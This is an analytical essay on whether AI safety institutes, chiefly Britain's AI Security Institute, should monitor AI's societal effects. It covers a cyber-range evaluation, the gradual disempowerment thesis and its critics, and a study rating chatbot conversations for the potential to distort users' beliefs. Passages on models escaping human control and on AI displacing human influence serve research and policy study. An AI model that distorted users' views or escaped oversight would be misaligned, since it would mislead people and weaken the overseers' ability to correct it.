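# Should AI Safety Institutes Monitor the Effects of AI on Society?

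## What the institutes do and what counts as a societal-scale effect

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and around ten governments now run one or something similar. Most of their work concerns what a particular model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help a novice make a biological weapon.

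Other worries about AI concern the effects on a country when millions of people and thousands of organizations use such models every day. Employers may hire differently, people may come to rely on chatbots for company, and officials may sign decisions that AI has made for them. The most far-reaching worry is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation in them. Whether the institutes should also track these effects depends a good deal on what they do now.

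### From Bletchley to a network

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. His government announced a taskforce on the most advanced models that April, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November at a summit of governments and companies at Bletchley Park. Ten companies and a dozen or so governments agreed there to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) described the risks they had in mind as "critical national security, safety and societal risks".

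The British body has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, uses a newer, longer name for the American body that includes "Super Intelligence". Ten members, including Kenya and the European Union, belong to an international network that AISI (2026) describes as devoted to the science of evaluation. The network has also dropped "safety" from its name.

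*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all small technical bodies inside government that worked on the safety of advanced AI and had no general responsibility for AI policy. None of the three had regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, regulates the European AI market as well as evaluating models. The UK institute, AISI, can't license or ban a model. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions.

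AISI has people, money and access. It reports more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. The American body gets about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the British budget by the Associated Press's count.

### One evaluation, from access to report

A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. The cyber test that AISI published on 1 December 2026 is a good example because the task is easy to picture and AISI was frank about what went wrong.

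To test a model, an institute needs its developer to provide access, often before the public can use it. In Britain, developers do this voluntarily, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to compel them. AISI can't test every model, so it chooses which to test by their estimated risk of harmful capabilities. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it bases that estimate on factors such as how much computing power went into training and how many people will be able to use the model.

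The testers also need something for the model to attack, so for this test they built a cyber range, a simulated computer network, called Zero Energy. The network belongs to an imaginary company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the American security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the work took five months. The designers planted no way in, so a model could succeed only by finding a weakness they didn't know about.

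In each run, the model got a machine connected to the network, but no login details or hints. Its one objective was to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the part of the network that held the research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the developer's safeguards against cyber requests were off. The results therefore concern what the models can do, not what the public versions would agree to do.

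A model may take a different path each time, so the testers repeat the run and count the successes. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports the results for two recent OpenAI models and an older one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that went to completion. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

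The result is weaker evidence about a well-run company than the tally suggests. AISI disclosed that a misconfigured router had let the models reach internal services directly, so they in effect began partway inside the network. No human defenders were watching, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the network had none of the cloud services that most real firms rely on. However, AISI thinks that better tools around the model, a bigger budget or a human steering it could all improve the score, and it described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". The test therefore sets a lower bound on the models' ability against a target that was in some ways easier to attack than a real one.

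The last step is the report, and the public sees only part of it. AISI's testers tell the developer about the problems they find, and the developer tries to fix them. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it shares some research only with certain agencies and companies. In this case, AISI published a technical report and the National Cyber Security Centre advised British organizations to revisit their risk assessments, but the outcome did not determine whether anyone could sell a model.

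### Some terms

Nobody observed a population during that procedure, and for Zero Energy nobody needed to. Such a test cannot detect some other effects of AI. A *societal-scale effect* is a change in a population, market or institution that arises from many uses of AI and that nobody can identify by examining any single model. If a country's students write less well after a decade of AI help, inspecting the models they used will not reveal the decline, so someone has to study the students themselves.

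*Structural risk* means harm that comes from how AI changes incentives and institutions, without any model being misused or malfunctioning. Suppose law firms stop hiring trainees because AI does junior work well and cheaply. Each firm's decision is sensible and the software works as advertised, but in fifteen years the profession may be short of experienced lawyers who can tell when the software is wrong. Structural risks overlap with societal-scale effects, but the two are not the same. A national wave of AI-assisted hacking would be a societal-scale effect because it would arise from many separate uses, but the harm would come from ordinary misuse.

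*Monitoring* is repeated measurement of the same quantity over time, with published results. Researchers often can't directly measure what they want to study, so they use an *indicator*, a quantity they take as a sign of it. The share of adults who would ask a chatbot before a friend about a personal problem could be an indicator of *reliance*, meaning the dependence of people or organizations on AI for decisions, work or emotional support. Indicators can be misleading, though, and this share might rise because chatbots had improved or because people had fewer friends to ask.

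### Four activities that get confused

"Studying AI's impact on society" can refer to at least four kinds of work, with different subjects and different data.

One thing the institutes do is test models, which can look like social research when the topic is social. In an early study, AISI asked a language model for career advice on behalf of invented teenagers. For a teenager interested in French and History, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent. If they were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and mostly recommended becoming a historian. AISI counted this among its evaluations of societal impact, and the bias it found is large, but no real teenagers took part. To measure an effect on society, a researcher would also have to know how many teenagers ask chatbots about careers, how many take the advice, and whether their teachers would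 have steered them the same way.

Experiments on a model's users can at least partly answer the question about taking advice. Researchers randomly assign some people to use the model and others to go without it or use something else, then compare the groups. Because the assignment is random, a larger difference than chance would produce suggests that the model caused it. AISI has run large experiments of this kind on how chatbots persuade people, which were published in *Science*. But experiments usually study separate individuals for a limited time, so they don't show what happens when everyone has a chatbot, including the people on the other side of the argument.

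Mapping AI use means finding out which people, firms and offices use AI and for which tasks. AISI's 2024 plans included studying the kinds of tasks people give to AI at home and at work. Such a map shows exposure to AI. It could show that half of a ministry's letters begin as AI drafts, which is useful to know, but not whether the letters have got better or worse.

Monitoring a society over time means measuring the same thing in the same way, year after year, in a sample that includes people who don't use AI. It needs a baseline from before the change. It gives weak evidence of what caused a change, since much else changes in a country over the same years, so it works best alongside experiments.

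The institutes already do something that resembles monitoring. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack that the testers estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. These published, repeated measurements track what models can do, not how they affect hospitals, voters or firms.

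The two kinds of series also have to be maintained in opposite ways. People who test models have to keep replacing their tests. AISI warned in its Mythos Preview report that networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. It built a harder range, and two models solved that one the first time AISI used it. But someone who tracks loneliness for ten years has to keep the wording of the question the same, because a change in wording can be mistaken for a change in how lonely people are.

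### Three cases

Model tests provide most of the evidence about whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack, because the ability to attack belongs to the model and a single capable attacker can do serious damage. But AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, which would take an experiment with human participants. A success rate on a simulated network also can't be converted into a number of real break-ins, since attackers must also get round safeguards and avoid detection. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, disclosed that AI tools had enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Monitoring would go beyond single incidents like this one, for example by counting successful intrusions every year with the same definition of "successful". The advice that organizations should check their defences was sound even without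 such a count.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot, when it affects many people, is harder to study by testing. Testers could usefully check whether the model flatters users or discourages them from seeing friends, but this would not show how many people depend on it. The same warm reply might comfort one person through a bad week and replace another person's phone call to a sister. An experiment over several months could compare people who use the chatbot with people who don't, and a usage map could show how many turn to it for company. Only repeated surveys of the whole population would show whether people in general had fewer human confidants than before. Even then, it would be unclear whether chatbots had caused the change, because lonely people may be the ones who seek them out. Dependence can develop without anyone misusing the chatbot. If developers earn more from users who can't stay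 away, the incentive to build such products makes it a structural risk as well.

The third case is a government office whose staff approve whatever an AI drafts. Some invented figures show how a model test can mislead here. Suppose the office sends 10,000 decision letters a year and the AI gets 2% of its drafts wrong, or 200 drafts. Staff who read carefully and catch three-quarters of the errors let 50 bad letters through. The office then buys a model that gets only 1% wrong, and the staff, seeing how good it is, more or less stop reading and catch one error in ten. Of the 100 faulty drafts, 90 now reach the public, nearly twice as many as before, even though the model's error rate on its evaluation has halved.

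| | Older model, careful staff | Better model, inattentive staff |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts per 10,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Share of errors that staff catch | 75% | 10% |
| Wrong letters sent | 50 | 90 |

The share of drafts that staff approve unchanged is a poor indicator for this office, though an obvious one, because a figure of 98% could mean that the drafts are excellent or that nobody reads them. Reading time is a little better, until staff learn that they are being timed and leave documents open without reading them. A more reliable approach is to insert known errors into a sample of drafts and record how many the staff catch. Doing this once is an experiment on users, but it becomes monitoring if it is repeated every year across many departments and the results are published. Even then, the catch rate would miss part of what people fear in this case, which is that the staff might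 have stopped deciding anything, even if the drafts had no errors.

An institute that took on the second or third case would need survey samples, access to workplaces and years to gather results, none of which a cyber range requires. Whether AI safety institutes should monitor society therefore depends on four questions. Does the work fall within their remits, meaning what law, ministers or their own published agendas require or allow them to study? Do people who are good at testing models have the skills to measure effects across a population? Could an institute that depends on developers for access publish findings that those developers, or its own ministers, would rather not see? Would the institute survive if it published them?

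## Loss of human influence as something to be measured

An institute can monitor gradual disempowerment only if someone has worked out what to measure, and that depends on how people would lose their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its civilization even if no AI system ever tried to seize power and AI never made a sudden leap in ability.

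### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, cultures and states currently produce, broadly, what people want. They call this "alignment", a word that AI researchers more often apply to AI systems that do what people want. They claim only that some alignment exists and that nothing guarantees it will last, not that our institutions are just or satisfy everybody.

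According to Kulveit and colleagues, two things maintain human influence. People exercise *explicit control* when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. *Implicit alignment* arises because economies, cultures and states can't run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labor has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century, so firms have to attract both customers and workers. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than voting, and that we overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

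The nearest thing to a test case is the rentier state, which gets much of its income from oil or similar sources and so depends less on its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such states can become more independent of their citizens. The comparison is suggestive but loose. Norway has plenty of oil and remains a democracy, though it was already one before it found the oil and never stopped taxing people.

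The next premise is that AI removes the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other work. AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, leaving them much less to move on to. Firms that keep humans in charge would lose business to firms that don't, and states would face similar pressure from rival states. Both kinds of protection would then weaken together. Strikes would have no force if employers could do without the strikers, and consumers without wages would have little to spend.

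Culture would drift for a related reason. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can produce, spread and even consume culture, an ideology could survive even if it ruined its human followers. AI could also get better at profitable things that already harm people, such as making entertainment addictive.

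Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to correct the economy, or on voters to correct the state, can simply move the problem. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can eat, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

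The result could take a milder or a harsher form. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but make a shrinking share of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways livelier than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy. Ordinary statistics on poverty and health would pick up absolute disempowerment, but relative disempowerment could look like an economic boom.

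### Where critics attack it

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique written as rough notes for an online forum, argues that people can lose their wages without losing their income. By default, humans will own the AI systems and data centers. If the AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If they do earn wages, competition among easily copied workers could push wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. The critique therefore predicts that wealth will concentrate among a few people, which is different from all of humanity losing out.

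The critic extends this to culture and the state. People with money would still decide which films and songs make a profit. Presidents and chief executives would still hold their formal powers, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose those powers. The argument assumes that developers have largely solved *misalignment*, in which AI systems pursue goals that people don't want. On that assumption, the critic guesses that the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

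The economic objection seems right, but it offers little reassurance to the majority, who own little capital. Ownership may not protect the owners forever either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite its strong position. The cultural objection is weaker because it treats what people want as fixed. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, so whoever produces most of the culture would also influence the demand for it.

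Both sides of the dispute expect labor's share of income to fall, so a monitor would learn very little about which side is right by observing that fall. Figures on who owns capital would be more informative, as would evidence on whether the owners still direct their AI systems or only receive the proceeds.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the premise that drift in one place would cause more drift in the others. He objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse and no real opposition. People have often fought over new technologies, he argues, and their beliefs about a technology can change what happens with it, much as a rumor can make a sound bank fail. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider checks and balances and explain why they expect them to fail. But their historical examples mainly show that the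 powerful can corrupt such checks, and the tobacco case supports both sides. The industry delayed regulation for decades, but many governments then taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking in public places. So a monitor should also record resistance, including strikes, lawsuits and new laws, and whether any of it changed how organizations used AI.

The forum critic also argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond, so most of the work can wait until the danger is clearer. That may be true of remedies, but measurement has to start earlier, because people can't respond to a slow trend that nobody is recording. The critic adds that handing decisions to AI may be good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might serve them better than they serve each other. If so, a fall in the number of decisions that people make isn't by itself evidence of harm.

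### Proposed indicators and existing data

Kulveit and colleagues call for measurements in each of their three domains. For the economy, they want to measure AI's share of GDP, separate from the shares of labor and capital, as well as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. For culture, they propose tracking how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI have become. For politics, their indicators include the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, the complexity of legislation, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They would also look for early signs that changes in one domain were driving changes in another, for instance through AI's role in lobbying.

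One item on the list, testing whether models can sway people emotionally, write persuasive prose or invent ideologies, resembles what the institutes already do. Most of the others would need new data and some awkward conventions. For example, if a lawyer spends ten minutes checking a contract that AI drafted, a statistician has to decide how much of the fee to attribute to AI. Complexity is also a doubtful indicator, because legislators were passing incomprehensible laws long before AI could have influenced them.

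One existing attempt at measurement is *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard devoted to gradual disempowerment. Its stated purpose is to gather metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society. However, AI can gain influence without people losing any. An immigrant who uses AI to write to her landlord adds to AI's role in housing disputes, but she may also be getting her way for the first time. Metrics of AI's influence therefore can't directly show how much influence people have lost.

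*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied individual users on a much larger scale, analyzing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person holds false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for these things. They used one AI model to screen out irrelevant conversations and another to rate the rest from "none" to "severe".

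Severe potential was rare. The most common type, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. That would still be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm, such as users regretting that they had sent messages Claude wrote.

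The ratings are less precise than the decimals suggest. The researchers found that the rating model's scores were within one level of human raters' scores over 95% of the time. But the scale has only four levels, and rating a severe case as moderate would still count as agreement.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, moderate or severe potential appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They warn that this could reflect a change in which kinds of users gave feedback, or users coming to trust AI more. Privacy rules restricted them to single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. Their study provides some evidence about what happens to people while they use AI, but very little about whether those people still have any influence over an employer or a government.

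Mathematical definitions haven't closed this gap. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives a formal metric of human power based on people's capacity to attain their goals. The metric leaves out their capacity to influence other people, which is mainly what voting, striking and petitioning involve. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal definition, even within military AI, and suggests that long-running studies might detect it once it is defined.

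### Adoption is not disempowerment

The biggest difficulty with these indicators is that many of them count how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered in any important sense. Many people would think it was wonderful. A programmer who knows exactly what she wants and gets it in an afternoon has more control over her work than before, but adoption figures count her the same as a programmer who accepts code he can't read because his deadline leaves no time to learn.

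Kulveit and colleagues ask, as one of their open research questions, how to distinguish AI that augments people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

The forum post proposes supplementing adoption metrics with other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use AI in a given job or sector. It suggests that people may be losing influence if they can no longer predict how a system will behave, or if they say they are losing it. An artist who can realize a particular vision has more power than one who types prompts and picks the best result. An interviewer could ask the artist what she had in mind before she started and how close she got.

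Interviews can miss a loss of influence because people may be happy with an arrangement that weakens them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Some users who acted on Claude's words regretted it only later. Interviewers should therefore speak to people again after six months, and also test what they can do.

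### An invented benefits office

All the figures in this example are invented. A benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a year about who qualifies. Over several years, the share of decisions that AI drafts rises from 10% to 80%, and the share of those drafts that staff override falls from 12% to 1%.

As in the earlier example of a government office, the override rate may have fallen because the AI improved or because staff stopped reading its drafts. It may also have fallen because staff read every word but no longer know the rules well enough to notice a mistake. The figures fit all three explanations. If staff override only faulty drafts, the override rate is the share of drafts that are faulty multiplied by the share of faults that staff catch. In the first year, 15% of drafts are faulty and staff catch 80% of the faults, which gives an override rate of 12%. A later rate of 1% could mean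 that 1.25% of drafts are faulty and staff still catch 80% of the faults, or that 10% are faulty and staff catch only 10% of the faults.

| | First year | Later, if AI is better | Later, if staff approve uncritically | Later, if staff have lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Faulty drafts | 150 | 100 | 800 | 800 |
| Overrides | 120 (12%) | 80 (1%) | 80 (1%) | 80 (1%) |
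| Wrong decisions sent | 30 | 20 | 720 | 720 |
| Successful appeals, if one wrong decision in ten leads to one | 3 | 2 | 72 | 72 |
| Caught, out of 200 seeded errors | 160 | 160 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct decisions when staff work without AI | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% |

The office's own reports would contain only the rows for drafts and overrides. It would have to go looking for the rest.

Seeded errors, the planted mistakes suggested for that earlier office, reveal the catch rate. The forum post recommends them for exposing people who rubber-stamp AI decisions. Here they would also help estimate how good the AI is, since dividing the override rate by the catch rate gives the share of faulty drafts. That works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. A commenter on the post adds that testers tend to plant the kinds of error they expect, and that oversight can fail for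 reasons such a test won't reveal. For example, a clerk may see a mistake and keep quiet because she fears being blamed if her correction is wrong.

Appeal outcomes are cheaper to collect, because tribunals already record them. They would distinguish the good case from the two bad ones, but not the bad ones from each other. They also mostly reveal wrongful refusals, because people seldom appeal when the office wrongly pays them. A fall in appeals might mean that claimants had given up. Having independent experts re-decide a random sample of cases would avoid these problems but cost more.

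To distinguish inattention from lost skill, the office could randomly select some cases over a month, have staff decide them without an AI draft, and ask experts to check the results. Staff who had only stopped paying attention would decide about as well as they did years earlier, while those who had lost the skill would do worse. In a real office, the trial would probably find some of both, and also that the AI had improved.

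Losing a skill wouldn't matter in every job. Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They would count the loss if the skill was essential to seeing a situation accurately or acting on one's values, and judging a benefits claim seems to qualify. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how such a loss could become permanent as institutions delegate to AI, human abilities decline, and people eventually can't contest the AI's decisions. An office whose staff get 70% of manual cases right can't easily switch the AI off, even if its minister orders it to.

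### What a monitor would need

The invented office could interpret its manual trial only because someone had recorded how well staff decided cases before AI arrived. That baseline is easy to collect while AI drafts 10% of decisions. Once AI drafts 80%, staff still handle a fifth of the cases alone, but those may be the cases too unusual for the AI, which would make staff accuracy on them a poor measure of their accuracy in general. An institute that began measuring only after it had clear evidence of a problem might have no baseline for comparison.

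It would also need data from many years. If one office tests its staff with 200 seeded errors a year and the catch rate falls from 80% by one percentage point a year, it would take eight or nine years to distinguish the decline from chance. Testing many offices with the same method would shorten that. Even a well-measured decline would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows at what point lost influence becomes difficult to win back. Kulveit and colleagues list such thresholds among the open questions.

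All of this requires access. Testers would need permission to put false cases into a working system, and a reliable way to remove them before a real claimant lost money. The office would have to accept a slower month during the manual trial and the possibility of an embarrassing result. Companies would similarly have to let outsiders see who or what approves their hiring and spending. An institute would also need people who could design such trials, who may not be the people who build cyber ranges.

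Finally, a monitor would have to state its theory of influence, because its verdict on the same office would depend on the theory. In the version where the AI really has improved and the staff are still alert, the office sends out fewer wrong decisions. That is an improvement if people have influence when institutions give them what they want. Kulveit and colleagues' theory gives more reason to worry, because a state that needs fewer officials has fewer people who might refuse a cruel instruction. If influence means being able to change what an institution does, none of the rows in the table measures it. A monitor with that theory would wait for parliament to change the eligibility rules, then check how soon the decisions changed and whether they changed as parliament intended.

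## The remit of the UK AI Security Institute

Planting false cases in a benefits office, or asking the public the same question for ten years, requires both permission and skill. AISI is a natural candidate for such work because it has more money and staff than its American counterpart and has hired social scientists as well as engineers. No law sets out what it may study. Its remit comes from the government's founding paper of November 2023, the announcement of its new name in February 2025, and the research agenda it published in May 2025.

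### The founding paper

The UK government gave the new institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, but did not specify what kind of surprise. Its working definition of AI safety was just as broad, covering physical, psychological, social and economic harms to anyone from a single person to the whole world. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, wrote that AI could change labor markets faster than any previous technology. She also warned that it could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few".

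The paper proposed four areas for early evaluations. The first three were how much models could help malicious people, how easily someone could break their safeguards, and whether they could escape human control. The fourth was societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination, and effects on democracy and on trust in institutions. The government expected some of this work to happen after a model's release and to draw on usage data and incident reports. It also suggested that the institute might learn to measure "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects of integrating AI into society", and might gather and share data on where people were using AI.

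The idea that a model-testing body should also monitor society dates back to AISI's founding, but the commitment was weak. Early evaluations would "likely" cover the four areas, the institute "may" work on diffuse effects, and it "could" support the sharing of usage data. The government also wanted the institute to build on the work of existing bodies, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, without duplicating it. Elsewhere, the paper describes societal harms as something a model's capabilities might worsen, which brings them back to model testing. Nothing in the paper committed the institute to measuring effects on a population.

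### What the new name changed

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name would reflect a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

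Of those two excluded topics, only bias had been in the founding paper. AISI had already done research on it, and the study in which a model gave different career advice to richer and poorer teenagers is the kind of work that the announcement ruled out. The closest topic to freedom of speech in the founding paper was disinformation, which is hard to study without being accused of censorship, and Kyle may have wanted to keep the institute out of that argument. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he described its staff as scientists and said they were not politicians, "nor should they be".

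Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, insisted that nothing had really changed, describing security as the team's "essential remit" and as what it had always focused on. That is not quite accurate, since the founding paper put both safety and security in scope and gave societal impacts a separate heading. The claim is more defensible if he meant where most of the effort had gone, because AISI's first technical update, in May 2024, was about cyber, chemistry, biology, AI agents and safeguards.

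Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop remedies for discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which promotes safe adoption. Both may be useful, but as he described them, neither would measure how much discrimination AI causes across the country. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute worried that "a whole range of harms to people and society" would go unaddressed.

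That was a reasonable fear, but the announcement didn't go that far. Kyle neither renewed nor withdrew the rest of the societal list: persuasion, psychological harm, privacy, democracy, and trust in institutions. He explicitly kept loss of control, and said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. He also told Parliament that Britain must not ignore the risks from AI models themselves as it deployed AI across its economy and society. A director who wanted to study AI's effects on society could still find some support in these statements.

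### An agenda broader than the announcement

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed six risk domains, two of them largely about society. It came out less than three months after the announcement, which, taken at face value, suggested that the societal work would shrink.

One, called Human Influence, covers the ways AI might manipulate, persuade or deceive people, including through one-sided emotional bonds with a chatbot. Its researchers mostly run laboratory studies of users, and some surveys of public attitudes. The other, Societal Resilience, was new in 2025 and covers risks that emerge as widely deployed AI interacts with economic and social structures. It aimed to understand "how societal-scale risks are emerging over time", which is very close to a monitoring duty.

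AISI planned to track how businesses, organizations and individuals use AI, both with numbers and through interviews, case studies and field observation. It would concentrate on sectors where people encounter AI in ways they can't necessarily control or consent to. That describes a benefits claimant rather well. The large-scale risks it hoped to model were:

- widespread overreliance on AI
- instability in markets or communications when many AI agents interact
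- harm to health or security from unreliable outputs
- threats to economic stability from changes in the labor market
- risks from building AI into critical infrastructure
- the mass spread of AI-generated content.

Compared side by side, the three texts don't show a steady retreat from society.

| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | New name, February 2025 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
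| Bias and discrimination | Listed for evaluation | Excluded | Not among the listed risks |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Listed for evaluation | Not mentioned | A domain of its own |
| Crime | Cybercrime listed | New team | A domain of its own |
| Jobs | In the foreword only | Mentioned only as a benefit | Listed as a risk to economic stability |
| Data on how people use AI | A possible source | Not mentioned | Collection planned |
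| Models escaping human control | Listed for evaluation | Kept | A domain of its own |
| Concentration of power | In the foreword only | Not mentioned | Not among the listed risks |

The agenda isn't a firm mandate either. AISI called it a snapshot that could change, and it describes its criteria for choosing risks inconsistently. In one passage, a risk qualifies if it could cause severe and widespread harm *or* threaten national security, while another passage requires both. Much of the societal work would qualify only under the first version. For example, millions of people relying too heavily on chatbots could clearly be a severe and widespread harm, but it is harder to explain why that would threaten national security.

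### The Societal Resilience team

The AI Security Institute introduced the team in July 2025 in *Navigating the uncharted*. Its job is to monitor the deployment of frontier AI in different settings and give the government evidence-based assessments of the risks. The team looks for serious harms that current or near-term models make possible, and prefers those it can feasibly track and act on.

The team began with four priorities. *Critical overreliance* means depending on AI for decisions about things like energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications, which could lead to an accident or a widespread failure. *Emotional dependence* on AI companions and other humanlike systems could leave users open to manipulation, especially if they are young or vulnerable. *Fraud and crime* covers scams that AI makes more convincing and easier to run in bulk. *Financial system instability* is the danger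 that AI agents making interconnected decisions in markets could cause a crash or leave firms short of cash. The team was also interested in monitoring AI's effects on the information ecosystem and the labor market, and its use in education, healthcare and justice.

It then set out four steps. First, the team would map where people use AI, for which tasks and in which sectors, including unapproved uses. Second, it would measure which groups and systems are most vulnerable, and how harms to individuals could build into a wider crisis. Third, it would build monitoring systems, with ways of collecting data and indicators of risk, to track these risks as AI improved and spread. Finally, it would test remedies, from technical safeguards to government policies, to find out which work in practice.

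Researchers can do most of this in a single study, but the third step needs continued funding after public interest in the first results has faded.

The team is new and has limited staff, so it makes sense for it to prefer harms it can feasibly track. But this preference also favors problems that already have decent data. Banks count fraud and exchanges record every trade, but nobody records which official decisions are now effectively made by AI.

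### What AISI has published since

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains the fullest public results. Most of it covers what models can do, but a chapter on societal impacts includes three measurements relevant to the team's priorities.

The first is a survey of 2,028 people, chosen to match the British census. A third of them had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 8% did so every week and 4% every day. The survey question would make a useful indicator. If AISI asked it again of another sample that size, a change of about three percentage points in the yearly figure would be larger than chance usually produces, assuming simple random samples. A second round would cost little compared with a cyber range, but AISI had announced none on its blog by late October 2026. The survey also came too late to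 provide a baseline from before people began turning to chatbots for support.

For the second, researchers studied a Reddit forum about AI companions during service outages. In one outage, posting rose to more than 30 times its hourly average, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or other symptoms of withdrawal. An outage is a good test because it takes the companion away from everyone at once, whether or not they wanted a break. But people who post on such a forum are probably more attached than most users, and people complain when any service they like goes down. The study gives good reason to think some people are dependent, but it doesn't show how many.

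The third is the closest to monitoring. AI agents often use outside tools through connectors called MCP servers, which might let an agent look up a share price or move money. The researchers sorted more than 1,000 finance-related connectors into five levels by how much they let an agent do by itself. They tracked the mix of levels among newly published connectors each month from December 2024 to July 2025. Connectors that let agents act, rather than only read and analyze, made up a growing share, with the sharpest rise in the last month.

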